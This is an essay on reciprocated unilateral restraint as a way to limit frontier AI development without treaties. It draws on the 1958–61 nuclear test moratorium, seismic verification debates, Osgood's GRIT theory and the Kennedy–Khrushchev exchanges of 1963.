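# Reciprocated unilateral restraint as a way to limit frontier AI without treaties

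## What reciprocated unilateral restraint is and when it can work

Reciprocated unilateral restraint is a form of arms control in which one state chooses to adopt a limit and a rival responds with a comparable one, without a treaty or agreed inspection. The limit may be a cut in weapons or a moratorium, which is a declared halt to an activity such as testing. The declaring state can end a moratorium on its own. The United States and the Soviet Union tried the method repeatedly during the Cold War, mostly for nuclear weapons. It has attracted fresh interest as arms control treaties lapse, and some people who want to slow artificial intelligence (AI) development have also taken up the idea.

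Bunn and Holloway (1998), in *Arms Control without Treaties?*, used the term "reciprocal unilateral measures" for actions, not words, that one of two rivals takes without a written obligation to the other. Their definition is broad enough to include a state that cuts its forces to save money and expects nothing specific in return. Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, also define a unilateral initiative as a step a state can take without demanding a response. Both definitions describe the first step, which limits only the side that takes it. The restraint is reciprocated when the rival takes a step too.

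"Unilateral" means that each government makes its own decision, though it may still talk to its rival. Bunn and Holloway believed that secret talks came before every successful conditional exchange of the 1960s. The pledges are "unverified" only in the sense that nobody has agreed to inspections. Each side still watches the other with its own satellites, seismic stations and other sensors, which are known as national technical means. The state that makes the pledge can also volunteer evidence, for instance by inviting the rival's officials to a closed weapons plant. Arms control specialists call this demonstrative verification.

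### Treaties, joint statements, habits and one-sided cuts

A treaty is formally negotiated, creates a legal obligation and spells out what each party must do. It usually provides for verification too, but *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40% had no oversight at all. According to *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre), several of the best-known Cold War treaties relied on each side's own intelligence for verification. The paper also argues that legal status has little effect on whether a limit lasts, because states comply mainly for fear that a rival will answer a violation in kind. That may understate the value of treaties a little, since a written text at least settles what the parties promised, and leaving it is politically damaging.

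A politically binding agreement is a public commitment by governments that no court can enforce. In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that they would stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. Bunn and Holloway thought this came very close to a pair of conditional unilateral pledges, but they preferred to class it as an informal agreement because the two presidents issued one joint statement. Under reciprocated unilateral restraint, governments issue separate statements.

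Tacit restraint involves no declaration. *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (Schelling 2005, first published in 1960) gives the example of patrolling bombers. American crews stayed on their side of certain lines that the Soviet Union could presumably recognise, and as far as Schelling knew, the two governments conveyed such "traffic rules" only by keeping to them. Habits of this kind can be durable, but a rival who sees one broken may not know whether it was ever a rule. With a public pledge, the rival can compare behaviour with what was promised.

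Unilateral restraint that the other side doesn't reciprocate is just one-sided disarmament. Between 1953 and 1961 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev cut his armed forces by more than two million men. The Eisenhower administration dismissed the cuts as propaganda that economic trouble had forced on him, and made no comparable cuts. In 1961, after Khrushchev put pressure on West Berlin, President Kennedy asked for more missiles and called up reserves. Khrushchev then publicly abandoned the cuts he had announced the year before.

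### What a state gains and what it risks

The most obvious advantage of unilateral restraint over a treaty is speed. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Strategic Nuclear Weapons* (2002) compared the two methods. The START I treaty on long-range nuclear weapons took nine years to negotiate. The US Senate approved its successor, START II, three years after it was signed. The Russian parliament approved it four years after that, with conditions, and it never entered into force. A president acting alone doesn't need a partner to agree to the wording or two-thirds of the Senate to vote for it. In 1991, US bombers came off alert within days of a presidential announcement.

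Officials tend to stress the flexibility of reciprocated restraint. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Arms Control With and Without Agreements* (1984), by the agency's director Kenneth Adelman, recommended "individual, parallel restraint" partly because governments could modify it more easily than a treaty when circumstances changed. Bidgood and Revill add that parallel steps suit rivals with different arsenals, since each can choose cuts that fit its own forces. Finding suitable steps can still be difficult, though. When the Carter administration wanted to cancel its neutron bomb, a warhead that kills mainly by radiation, it asked Moscow for a concession in another field because the Soviet Union had no neutron bomb to cancel. Moscow proposed that both sides renounce neutron bombs, and Washington rejected the offer as inadequate.

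A pledge of November 2001 shows the drawbacks. President George W. Bush announced that the United States would cut its "operationally deployed" strategic warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200 over ten years, whatever Russia did. President Putin welcomed the cut and asked for a treaty. He had reason to want one, because nobody had agreed on what "operationally deployed" meant, and the Congressional Research Service calculated that the same force could come to more than 2,700 warheads under the older treaties' counting rules. The United States would also keep warheads in storage, which it could in time use to rebuild a force of 5,500 to 6,000. Washington liked being free to reverse course, and that freedom worried Moscow. In May 2002 the two governments settled on a short treaty that left most of it intact.

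The rival may also fail to respond. Most leaders have protected themselves by offering to stop only if the rival stops too. Bunn and Holloway found that all but one of the reciprocated measures between 1957 and 1972 took this form. A condition shields the leader from critics at home and makes clear to the rival's bureaucracy exactly what to do, but it is less effective at changing minds. Mikhail Gorbachev attached no condition when he announced a cut of 500,000 Soviet troops in December 1988, the measure that Bunn and Holloway judged most important in its long-term results. NATO did respond, but Soviet generals and conservatives complained that the response was inadequate and blamed the civilian leadership for giving away the country's security.

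### The strategic problem as a repeated game

*Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) notes that states cannot guarantee they will keep their promises, because no authority stands above them. Restraint lasts only if each side prefers it to cheating. The prisoner's dilemma, a standard model in game theory, shows why such restraint is hard to sustain. Two rivals each choose between restraint and racing. Each does best by racing while the other holds back, and worst by holding back alone. In a single round, racing is the better choice whatever the other side does, so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

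Repeated interaction changes the calculation because a government that cheats stands to lose the future benefits of mutual restraint. Let R be the payoff per period from mutual restraint, P the lower payoff from mutual racing, and T the high payoff from cheating while the rival still holds back. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a government gives the next period relative to the present one. Let L be the number of periods before the rival detects the cheating and responds, after which both sides race permanently.

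A state that keeps its pledge receives R in every period. Since 1 + d + d² + … adds up to 1/(1 − d), the value of restraint is:

R / (1 − d)

A cheat receives T for L periods and P in every period afterwards. The value of cheating is:

[T(1 − d^L) + P × d^L] / (1 − d)

Restraint holds if the value of keeping the pledge is at least as large. Multiplying both sides by (1 − d) leaves R ≥ T(1 − d^L) + P × d^L. Collecting the terms in d^L gives:

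d^L ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

If T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and d = 0.9, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. Restraint survives a lag of six periods, where d^L is about 0.53, but fails at seven, where it is about 0.48. Keeping the pledge is worth 30 in total, while cheating is worth 14 if the rival answers after one period, 28.7 after six and 30.9 after seven. The numbers are arbitrary, but in real cases too, a modest delay in detection can turn a pledge worth keeping into one worth breaking, even though nothing else about the rivalry has changed.

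The calculation assumes that after detection, both sides return to racing on equal terms. If the head start instead gives the cheater a lasting payoff of 3 per period, the same as under mutual restraint, then 3 replaces P and the right-hand side rises to 1. Even a one-period lag is then too long.

Passing the test makes restraint possible, but each government will still sensibly race if it expects the other to, so someone has to change that expectation. Schelling thought a first step could do this. One side proposes restraint by practising it, and continues only as long as the rival matches it. He insisted that the common interest "does not depend on trust and good faith". He also thought that blunt limits would last longer than fine-grained ones, because two rivals who each choose their own exceptions are unlikely to choose the same ones, and the resulting ambiguity erodes the restraint.

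Evidence that the model describes real behaviour is mixed. James Morrow's study of 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991, which Lamberth and Scharre cite, found that when one side violated the laws of war, the other almost always did too. That supports the threat at the centre of the model, although it concerns conduct in battle and not peacetime weapons programmes. Laboratory evidence fits the model less well. In *Facing the Grim Truth* (Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko, 2026), students played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against a computer that they knew was using the "Grim" strategy, which cooperates until the first betrayal and never again. Only 1–3% of them played exactly as the theory predicts. Governments have more time and more advisers than students do, but it would still be rash to treat the inequality as a forecast. It is more useful as a guide to what makes restraint easier or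 harder.

### Observability, reversibility and domestic politics

Observability is how reliably and how soon a rival can tell whether a pledge is being kept. Better observation shortens L, which is the most direct way to make cheating unattractive. Reliability matters as much as speed, but the formula leaves it out. If a sensor registers an innocent event as a violation, the side relying on it may resume racing against a rival that kept its pledge.

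Reversibility is how quickly and easily a party can resume what it gave up, and whether it can regain the ground lost meanwhile. The danger is breakout, which means resuming the restrained activity, openly or in secret, to gain a lead before the rival can respond. The response window is the time between detecting a breakout and suffering a lasting disadvantage. If the honest side can restart within that window, it is roughly right to assume an equal race afterwards; otherwise, there may be a permanent winner.

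This creates an awkward choice for whoever moves first. Bidgood and Revill advise states that want a rival to reciprocate to pick measures that require real sacrifice and are hard to reverse, since the rival can dismiss a lesser gesture as propaganda. But a state that cannot easily restart suffers most if the other side cheats. The inequality tests only the temptation to cheat and leaves out the payoff from holding back alone, which a cautious defence minister will probably consider first.

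Leaders' payoffs depend on domestic politics and may differ from their countries' interests. A government short of money gains more from mutual restraint, so R rises. A government halfway through building a new generation of weapons gives up more by stopping, and Bidgood and Revill suggest that unilateral initiatives do better once weapons programmes have levelled off. Adelman, in the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency paper, expected resistance from American conservatives who feared that only the United States would show restraint. A leader who thinks mainly about the next election has a low d. If d falls from 0.9 to 0.7 in the example above, restraint still works with a lag of one period but not with a lag of two. The condition for restraint must hold for both governments, using each one's own values.

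### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including unreleased ones. A single model can write software, analyse documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. Private companies build these models. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the main Chinese ones include Alibaba and Moonshot.

Developers train a model by adjusting billions of internal numbers until it performs well on enormous quantities of text and other data. Training takes compute, meaning the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models. Running a finished model for millions of users takes a great deal more. Compute matters for arms control because it is physical. A data centre occupies land and draws power, whereas a model is a file that somebody can copy.

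Governments have reasons to want limits on frontier AI. A very capable model could help an attacker break into computer networks or design a weapon, and its developers might fail to control it. In a race, each side is also tempted to skip safety tests for fear of falling behind. One possible limit is a complete pause. Another is pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of frontier AI capability without stopping it.

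A treaty limiting frontier AI would be difficult to write. Lamberth and Scharre, writing about military AI, compare the technology to electricity because it has countless civilian uses. They consider its definition so loose that a rule against "AI" would be about as clear as a rule against industrialisation. Compliance is hard to check in software, though they suggest that states could restrict computing hardware instead. They also worry that AI is too widespread for a small group of countries to control, but this is less of a concern at the frontier, where the cost of compute keeps the number of serious competitors small. As with nuclear weapons, an inspector who learns enough to confirm compliance may also learn where the other side is weak. With AI, the inspector might also leave with commercial secrets. A president can halt nuclear tests by giving an order to his own government, whereas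 a limit on frontier AI has to bind private companies whose income depends on the technology.

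## 1958 to 1961: the nuclear test moratorium and its collapse

The nuclear test moratorium was the first long trial of reciprocated restraint. From early November 1958 until the end of August 1961, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain set off no nuclear explosions. Each government had announced that it would stop testing, without signing a treaty. Their diplomats spent much of the period in Geneva, trying and failing to agree on a permanent ban.

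### Three governments stop

Public fear of fallout pushed all three countries towards a halt in testing. Fallout is the radioactive debris that an open-air explosion scatters, sometimes around the world. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) counts 231 atmospheric tests by the three countries between 1953 and 1958. In 1954 debris from an American hydrogen bomb, about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, fell on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. President Eisenhower thought testing was ruining his country's image. "Everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers," he told his National Security Council that May. But the Atomic Energy Commission, which made American nuclear weapons, and senior Pentagon officials wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union, and Eisenhower was reluctant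 to oppose the commission.

The Soviet Union moved first, announcing on 31 March 1958 that it would stop all tests provided the United States and Britain did the same. The timing suited Moscow. Soviet scientists had finished an intensive series nine days earlier, as Richards and Zavales (1996) point out in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, and an American series was due to start within weeks. Eisenhower called the announcement a "gimmick". In his *Letter to Nikita Khrushchev, Chairman, Council of Ministers, U.S.S.R* (1958), he objected that Moscow had promised in "bold headlines" not to test, then added "in small type" that it might test if the Americans went ahead. His own administration had considered announcing a suspension that March but dropped the idea, according to papers listed in the Office of the Historian's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

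Britain also tested nuclear weapons, so the West could not offer a complete halt without Britain. The State Department sent its draft reply to London, where Prime Minister Harold Macmillan revised it, according to an Office of the Historian *Editorial Note*.

The Americans went ahead with their tests in the Pacific, but Eisenhower also proposed that scientists from both sides study how to police a ban. Khrushchev objected that stopping tests was a political question, but then agreed to the study. A panel of American scientists under the physicist Hans Bethe reported that further testing by both countries would rapidly erode the American lead, which gave Eisenhower a military reason to stop as well as a diplomatic one.

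The scientists finished their work in Geneva on 21 August. The next day, in his *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* (1958), Eisenhower offered to withhold American tests for one year from the start of negotiations, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. He proposed to open the negotiations by 31 October. He would then extend the halt a year at a time, but only if an inspection system was working and other arms control talks were making progress. Britain joined the suspension. Khrushchev accepted the date for talks but criticised the time limit and the conditions. The Soviet and American declarations never quite matched, because the Soviet Union wanted a permanent end to tests and the United States had promised only a year.

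All three countries then hurried to test while they could. The United States completed a series of 37 tests in Nevada. The Soviet Union had halted its own tests for nearly six months while the Americans tested, but it resumed on 20 September. It conducted 34 tests in 1958, up from 16 the year before, according to official Russian figures reproduced by the Nuclear Weapon Archive.

The Soviet Union conducted two more nuclear tests after the deadline, in the first days of November. In his *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958), Eisenhower said the United States was no longer bound by its offer to suspend testing. But he continued the suspension "for the time being" and asked the Soviet Union to stop too, which it did. Had he followed game theory's "Grim" strategy, which permanently ends cooperation after a single violation, the moratorium would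 have ended in its first week.

### How much could each side see?

The US government knew about the November tests within days. That summer, the Conference of Experts in Geneva had agreed that explosions in the atmosphere were easy to detect from their sound waves, radio signals and radioactive debris. Tests deep underground were harder to identify because only their seismic waves reached distant instruments, and earthquakes produce those too.

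The experts relied on a method called first motion. An explosion pushes rock outwards in every direction, so the fastest seismic wave, the P-wave, should begin by lifting the ground at every distant station. In an earthquake, rock slips along a fault, and at some stations the ground moves down first. Analysts can also use arrival times from several stations to work out where the event took place. But the first movement of a weak signal disappears into background noise, so a monitoring network needs many stations, preferably close ones. The Western scientists also refused to rely on stations run by the country under suspicion, where someone could make an upward movement register as a downward one by switching a few wires.

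The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 stations. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 to identify 90% of events down to one kiloton, the force of a thousand tons of TNT. William Penney, who led the British delegation, suggested a compromise of 160 to 170 land stations and ten ships. He estimated that this would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more, about a third of the Hiroshima yield. That would leave 20 to 100 unexplained events a year for inspectors to visit. The conference adopted a system based on his plan, but did not settle who would decide when inspectors could go.

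The experts had based these estimates on a single underground nuclear explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test of 1957. The Nevada tests of October 1958 supplied more data, and in January 1959 the American negotiators told their Soviet counterparts that the proposed network would reach its 90% standard only at about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, testified to Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would look like five-kiloton explosions. Richards and Zavales compared his figures with what seismologists found later:

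| | Romney's estimate, 1959 | Later finding |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or more | 20,000 | 7,500 |
| Smallest magnitude a global network could reliably detect | 4 to 4.5 | 3 to 3.5 |
| Underground explosion that produces magnitude 4.75 | about 19 kilotons | about 10 kilotons in Nevada, 2.5 at the main Soviet site |
| Earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China that look like a five-kiloton test | 100 to 500 | about zero |

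Every error made detection look harder than it was. That doesn't prove bad faith, since only two of the new explosions had produced seismic data good enough for judging the system. But scientists on both sides read uncertain data in the way that suited their governments, as Barth shows in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*. At a second technical conference in late 1959, the two delegations fitted different formulas to the same explosions, where M is seismic magnitude and Y is yield in kilotons:

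American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + (2/3) log Y

The Americans expected a one-kiloton test to register at magnitude 3.65, and the Soviets expected 4.2. Because small earthquakes are far more common than larger ones, monitors would have to distinguish such a test from 25,000 earthquakes a year under the American formula, but from only 3,000 under the Soviet one. A later formula for the Nevada site gives magnitude 3.92, about halfway between the two.

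The Americans also brought a new theory of how to cheat. Albert Latter, a physicist at the defence research institute RAND, had calculated that if a bomb exploded in a large enough underground cavity, the surrounding rock would spring back instead of deforming permanently, and the seismic signal might shrink by a factor of up to 300. At that factor, a 300-kiloton explosion would look like a one-kiloton one. An American review panel thought a factor of ten more realistic. Chemical explosions in cavities in 1960 supported the principle, though with a factor below 300, and accompanying studies found that engineers could already hollow out such cavities in salt. Bethe favoured a test ban but helped to present the theory. He recalled that the Soviet scientists "seemed stunned", because the theory implied that the Americans thought them capable of cheating on a massive scale.

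These verification problems mattered more for the treaty than for the moratorium, which continued while the experts argued. The United States wanted about 20 inspections a year on Soviet territory, but the Soviet Union would accept only three. Americans were understandably suspicious of this reluctance, but Khrushchev had another motive. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have found "that we were in a relatively weak position".

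### Experiments too small to see

The moratorium had another gap, because nobody had defined a nuclear test. A nuclear weapon contains conventional explosives that squeeze uranium or plutonium until a chain reaction starts. In June 1959 designers at the Los Alamos laboratory warned that several American weapons might not be "one-point safe", meaning an accident that set off the explosives at a single point could cause a nuclear explosion. Designers usually checked for this with a nuclear test.

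*Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987) describes how Los Alamos worked around the moratorium. The laboratory detonated weapon assemblies containing too little nuclear material for a nuclear explosion, adding a little more each time until a chain reaction just began. Eisenhower approved the plan after the head of the Atomic Energy Commission assured him that no experiment would release more nuclear energy than a pound of high explosive. Los Alamos carried out 35 of these experiments between January 1960 and the end of the moratorium, at depths of 50 to 100 feet. The largest released nuclear energy equivalent to four-tenths of a pound of high explosive. A second laboratory, Livermore, carried out a smaller number in Nevada.

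The US government had ruled that the experiments were "not a nuclear weapon test", and it kept their details secret. This was reasonable on military grounds, because the experiments exposed dangerous faults and, according to Thorn and Westervelt, such experiments contribute almost nothing to new designs of the main type of weapon then in development. But Washington had granted itself an exception of the kind Schelling thought would erode restraint. If the Soviet government had found out, it would have had to rely on American assurances about how small the explosions were.

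### How the moratorium unravelled

By late 1959 Eisenhower was under pressure to resume full-scale testing. Nelson Rockefeller, the Republican governor of New York, argued on television that the country must not fall behind, as Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reported. Harold Brown, a Livermore physicist at the Geneva talks, cabled that foolproof detection was impossible and that the United States should start testing again, according to a summary by the Office of the Historian. Eisenhower chose a middle course. In his *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* (1959), issued on 29 December, he said that the United States considered itself free to resume testing but would give notice first. The American halt then had no end date, and the only commitment behind it was to give that warning.

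France, a NATO member that had made no pledge to stop testing, tested its first bomb in Algeria on 13 February 1960, with a yield of 60 to 70 kilotons. The chief Soviet negotiator later denounced the French tests as a serious obstacle and accused Washington of prolonging the talks for NATO's benefit. Restraint by the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union looked less equal to Moscow once another Western ally was testing.

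Even so, the Geneva talks nearly succeeded that spring. In March both sides accepted the outline of a treaty that would ban all tests except small underground ones, which a further moratorium would cover. They left the number of inspections and the length of that moratorium to a summit in Paris in May. On 1 May Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over their territory, which ended the chance of a deal at the summit.

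John F. Kennedy became president in January 1961 and offered small concessions, while the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories pressed him to test. Soviet negotiators showed little interest. US intelligence agencies later offered an explanation in *Special National Intelligence Estimate, SNIE 11–11–61, September 7* (Office of the Historian, 1961). They thought Soviet leaders had expected the Americans to resume testing first and take the blame, and that by July or August this no longer looked likely. The Soviet military wanted tests, particularly for missile defences. The confrontation over West Berlin added a political motive, because earlier shows of strength had failed to change the West's position.

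Soviet leaders had some reason to expect the United States to resume testing first. According to a Russian account by PRoAtom, Soviet intelligence had reported the Americans ready to test in 1961. The file list in the Office of the Historian's *August 1961* shows that Kennedy's advisers were writing to each other that month about a possible announcement on testing.

Khrushchev told his weapons scientists in July that testing would resume. The physicist Andrei Sakharov was the only one to object openly, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Nuclear Testing & Conscience*. Khrushchev replied that he would be "a jellyfish" if he listened to people like Sakharov (sakharov.space). According to a passage of Sakharov's memoirs reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2023), he had earlier proposed that the Soviet Union rely more on calculation and design weapons it could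 deploy without testing.

Moscow announced the decision on the evening of 30 August, Washington time. The first bomb exploded over Kazakhstan on 1 September. Three American acoustic stations recorded it, and within about twelve hours officials had located it near the Semipalatinsk test site.

### The tests of 1961 and the American reply

An enormous series of Soviet tests followed. The physicist John Foster counted 45 in 65 days, 14 of them above a megaton (a thousand kilotons), in his foreword to *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* (Ogle, 1985), a US Energy Department history. The official Russian list has 59 for 1961, so the Americans may have missed some small ones.

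Most of the explosive power came from tests at Novaya Zemlya, an Arctic archipelago. *A Review of Nuclear Testing by the Soviet Union at Novaya Zemlya* (Khalturin, Rautian and colleagues, 2005) lists 24 atmospheric tests there that autumn with a combined yield of 86.2 megatons, compared with 20.7 for all atmospheric tests at the site in 1957 and 1958. The biggest, on 30 October 1961, was the most powerful explosion ever set off by any country. Foster gave its yield as 63 megatons, the official Russian figure is 50, and Khalturin and colleagues prefer the 58 reported in Russian scientific papers. The design could have produced 100 megatons with a full load of nuclear fuel. The bomb accounts for about a tenth of the yield of all nuclear tests in history, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *An unearthly spectacle* (2021).

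Kennedy proposed a ban on atmospheric tests, which Khrushchev rejected on 9 September. Real Time 1960s' *Khrushchev Blames West for Soviet Nuclear Tests* quotes him as saying that Western threats over Germany had forced him to resume "with an aching heart". On 15 September the United States set off a small explosion in a tunnel in Nevada. It did not test in the atmosphere again until the following spring, partly because Kennedy faced strong political objections to fallout and partly because the country had dismantled most of its testing infrastructure in Nevada and the Pacific after 1958. Foster described the return to testing as "technically agonizing". The two countries tested more than 200 weapons in 1961 and 1962, before the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 confined them to underground tests.

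### Did the Soviet Union exploit the halt?

Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had prepared to test while its diplomats were negotiating. He was right about the preparations. Khalturin and colleagues report that during the moratorium the Soviet Union built a large area on Novaya Zemlya for tests of around 100 megatons. In 1960 it also began digging tunnels there for underground tests, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative. American intelligence analysts wrote in their September 1961 estimate that work at the test sites had been under way "for many months".

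The evidence that Khrushchev had planned all along to break the moratorium is weaker. The same estimate called the preparations "contingent" and dated the decision to late July, and the Russian account also puts the final decision in that month. Governments prepare for things they may never do, and the United States was also making preparations, though on a smaller scale. By late 1959, American officials were working on a plan to have the Nevada site ready at 90 days' notice.

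There is also no good evidence of secret Soviet tests. American officials worried about them throughout the moratorium, and the September estimate still left the possibility open. The official Russian list shows none in 1959 or 1960, but it omits experiments designed to yield less than a ton, so it does not rule out Soviet experiments like those at Los Alamos.

The Soviet Union gained a head start of more than half a year in atmospheric testing. This was useful, but the intelligence agencies thought the tests were very unlikely to produce new operational weapons within the next few months. The United States had time to respond. It had also entered the moratorium with the lead in weapon design that Bethe's panel wanted to protect, so almost three years of mutual restraint probably served it better than unlimited testing would have.

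The charge of exploitation is therefore about half right. The Soviet Union kept its pledge for 34 months and ended it by public announcement, which is all Eisenhower had promised to do. But Khrushchev had vowed for months, as Time reported, not to be the first to resume, and he gave less than two days' warning of the first explosion. The pledges covered explosions but not preparations for them, so a country that could prepare in secret had an advantage when the halt ended.

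American officials remembered the Soviet preparations to resume testing more than the 34 months of restraint. "If they fool us twice, it is our fault," Kennedy said in 1961. To win the military's support for the 1963 treaty, his administration promised to keep the country ready to resume atmospheric tests. The official in charge of that readiness programme later suggested that the government commission Ogle's history as a guide for anyone who might have to resume testing again. Thorn and Westervelt drew a different lesson. They argued that a country that depends on nuclear weapons "can get into serious trouble" during a moratorium even if its rival complies, because faults appear that it cannot fix without testing. Much of the testing expertise at Los Alamos had dispersed within a year.

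Foster finished his foreword in September 1985, a few weeks after Mikhail Gorbachev began a new unilateral moratorium. By then the Reagan administration had rejected Gorbachev's offer. Foster quoted Kennedy's remark and warned that the Soviet Union could prepare elaborate tests in secret, while the United States was "severely self-constrained".

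## 1961 to 1964: Osgood's theory and the Kennedy-Khrushchev exchanges

Around the time the test moratorium collapsed, the American psychologist Charles Osgood was working out how a government could deliberately start a chain of reciprocated restraint. He called his method Graduated and Reciprocated Initiatives in Tension-reduction, or GRIT, and set it out in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962). He described it as an arms race in reverse. In an arms race, one side takes a threatening step without negotiating it first, the other answers with its own, and both become more alarmed. Osgood thought conciliatory steps could build on each other in the same way.

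### Osgood's rules

Osgood assumed that each side expected the worst of the other. A single friendly gesture would then look like a trick or a sign of weakness, so he laid down rules for a whole series:

1. Announce each step in advance and explain that it belongs to a policy of reducing tension. Otherwise the rival may put it down to money trouble, as the Eisenhower administration did with Khrushchev's troop cuts.
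2. Invite the rival to respond, but let it choose how. It may have nothing equivalent to give up.
3. Carry out the step on the announced date, whatever the rival says. If no answer comes, continue with other small steps for some time.
4. Choose steps that the rival can check for itself.
5. Keep the ability to retaliate. Osgood wanted the United States to retain its nuclear deterrent and enough conventional forces to answer a local attack in proportion. He saw the deterrent as the security that made small risks affordable.
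6. Let the response decide the size of the next step. If the rival reciprocates, the next one can be bolder. If it tries to take advantage, resist firmly, then return to small conciliatory steps.

In current work, Bidgood and Revill repeat some of this advice, telling governments to fulfil a unilateral pledge publicly whether or not the rival reciprocates or even believes it. Osgood trusted public announcements more than they do, however. They recommend raising the idea privately first, so that the rival is less likely to dismiss it as propaganda.

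### Tit-for-tat and Schelling's tacit bargains

GRIT is easy to confuse with tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates in the first round and then copies the rival's last move. Tit-for-tat works well between players who start on good terms, but if two tit-for-tat players are already racing, each copies the other and the race never ends. To end it, one side has to hold back while the other is still racing, and Osgood's plan allowed for doing so several times in a row.

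The payoffs used earlier for the repeated game show what this costs. Let S be the payoff from holding back alone, k the number of periods without an answer, and p the chance that the rival then joins in for good. If it doesn't, both sides go back to racing. The attempt is worth making if:

p × d^k × (R − P) ≥ (1 − d^k) × (P − S)

The left side is the expected gain from ending the race, and the right side is the loss from waiting. With R = 3, P = 1, S = 0 and d = 0.9, three unanswered periods are worthwhile if the chance of success is at least 19%. Five periods require 35% and ten require 93%. If smaller opening steps cut the loss to a tenth, ten periods require only 9%. This favors starting small, although a step that gives up almost nothing is also weak evidence of good intentions.

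Thomas Schelling, by contrast, would have stopped if the rival did not match the first step. Osgood hoped to change the rival's beliefs about the other side's motives, while Schelling needed the two sides only to recognise the same limit. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) described asking people where and when they would meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Most chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all chose noon. He thought rivals could settle on limits in a similar way if one option stood out. Two armies can settle on "no gas" without talking, but "some gas" would leave them to guess how much is allowed.

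### June to October 1963

President Kennedy's speech at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963 is the usual example of GRIT. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitude to the Soviet Union and announced that talks on a test ban would soon open in Moscow. He also pledged that the United States would not test in the atmosphere "so long as other states do not do so", as the Office of the Historian records. The halt had a stated purpose, and both sides could already detect atmospheric tests. It did not restrict underground testing or the existing arsenal. The condition was closer to Schelling's approach than Osgood's, but Kennedy did not wait for a Soviet promise before starting.

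"The Kennedy Experiment" (1967), by the sociologist Amitai Etzioni, reconstructs the events that followed. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full. Within a day the Soviet Union dropped its objection to sending United Nations observers to Yemen, and the United States then stopped opposing full status for Hungary's delegation at the UN. On 15 June Khrushchev welcomed the speech and announced that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. Neither leader had given up much. The United States had finished a large series of atmospheric tests the previous November, and Etzioni thought the Soviet bombers were probably due to be phased out anyway.

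On 20 June the two governments agreed to set up the "hot line", a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. Khrushchev announced on 2 July that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and initialled the Limited Test Ban Treaty ten days later. Leaving out underground tests made agreement easier, because the two sides still disagreed about inspections. That spring the United States and Britain had asked for seven a year, but the Soviet Union would accept no more than three. According to a declassified history by the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (2025), Khrushchev withdrew even that offer when the Moscow talks began. The United States would not accept another unverified moratorium on underground tests after its experience in 1961.

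The two governments also promised to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The United States had no plans to put any there, and the Soviet Union had dropped its earlier demand that any such agreement also remove foreign military bases. Kennedy did not want to ask the Senate to approve another treaty, so both governments declared their intentions instead. On 17 October the UN General Assembly passed a resolution welcoming the declarations and calling on every country to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The resolution did not provide for inspections. A treaty followed in 1967.

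In October Kennedy also approved the sale of American wheat to the Soviet Union, but by then his administration was losing enthusiasm for further steps. Etzioni attributes this to officials' fear that public hopes were running too high, bitter objections from West Germany, and the approaching election year. Kennedy was assassinated on 22 November.

### Cuba and China as rival explanations

Etzioni concluded that the sequence broadly supported Osgood's theory, because tension eased after the first steps and progress slowed when the United States stopped taking them. He had published a similar plan in 1962, so he was not a neutral judge. His case also depends heavily on the order of events, and some of the Soviet "responses" had begun before the speech.

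Osgood's method cannot explain the Soviet concessions that came before its first step, Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963. Soviet negotiators became more flexible soon after the two countries came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962. They proposed placing automatic seismic stations on the territory of the nuclear powers, and Khrushchev offered two or three inspections a year as a political concession. According to the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, the Soviet Union decided in the spring of 1963 to negotiate on the hot line. In *Message From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, Khrushchev welcomed Kennedy's letter of 11 April, which seemed to him to seek new areas of cooperation. Kennedy could announce the Moscow talks on 10 June because Khrushchev had already accepted them.

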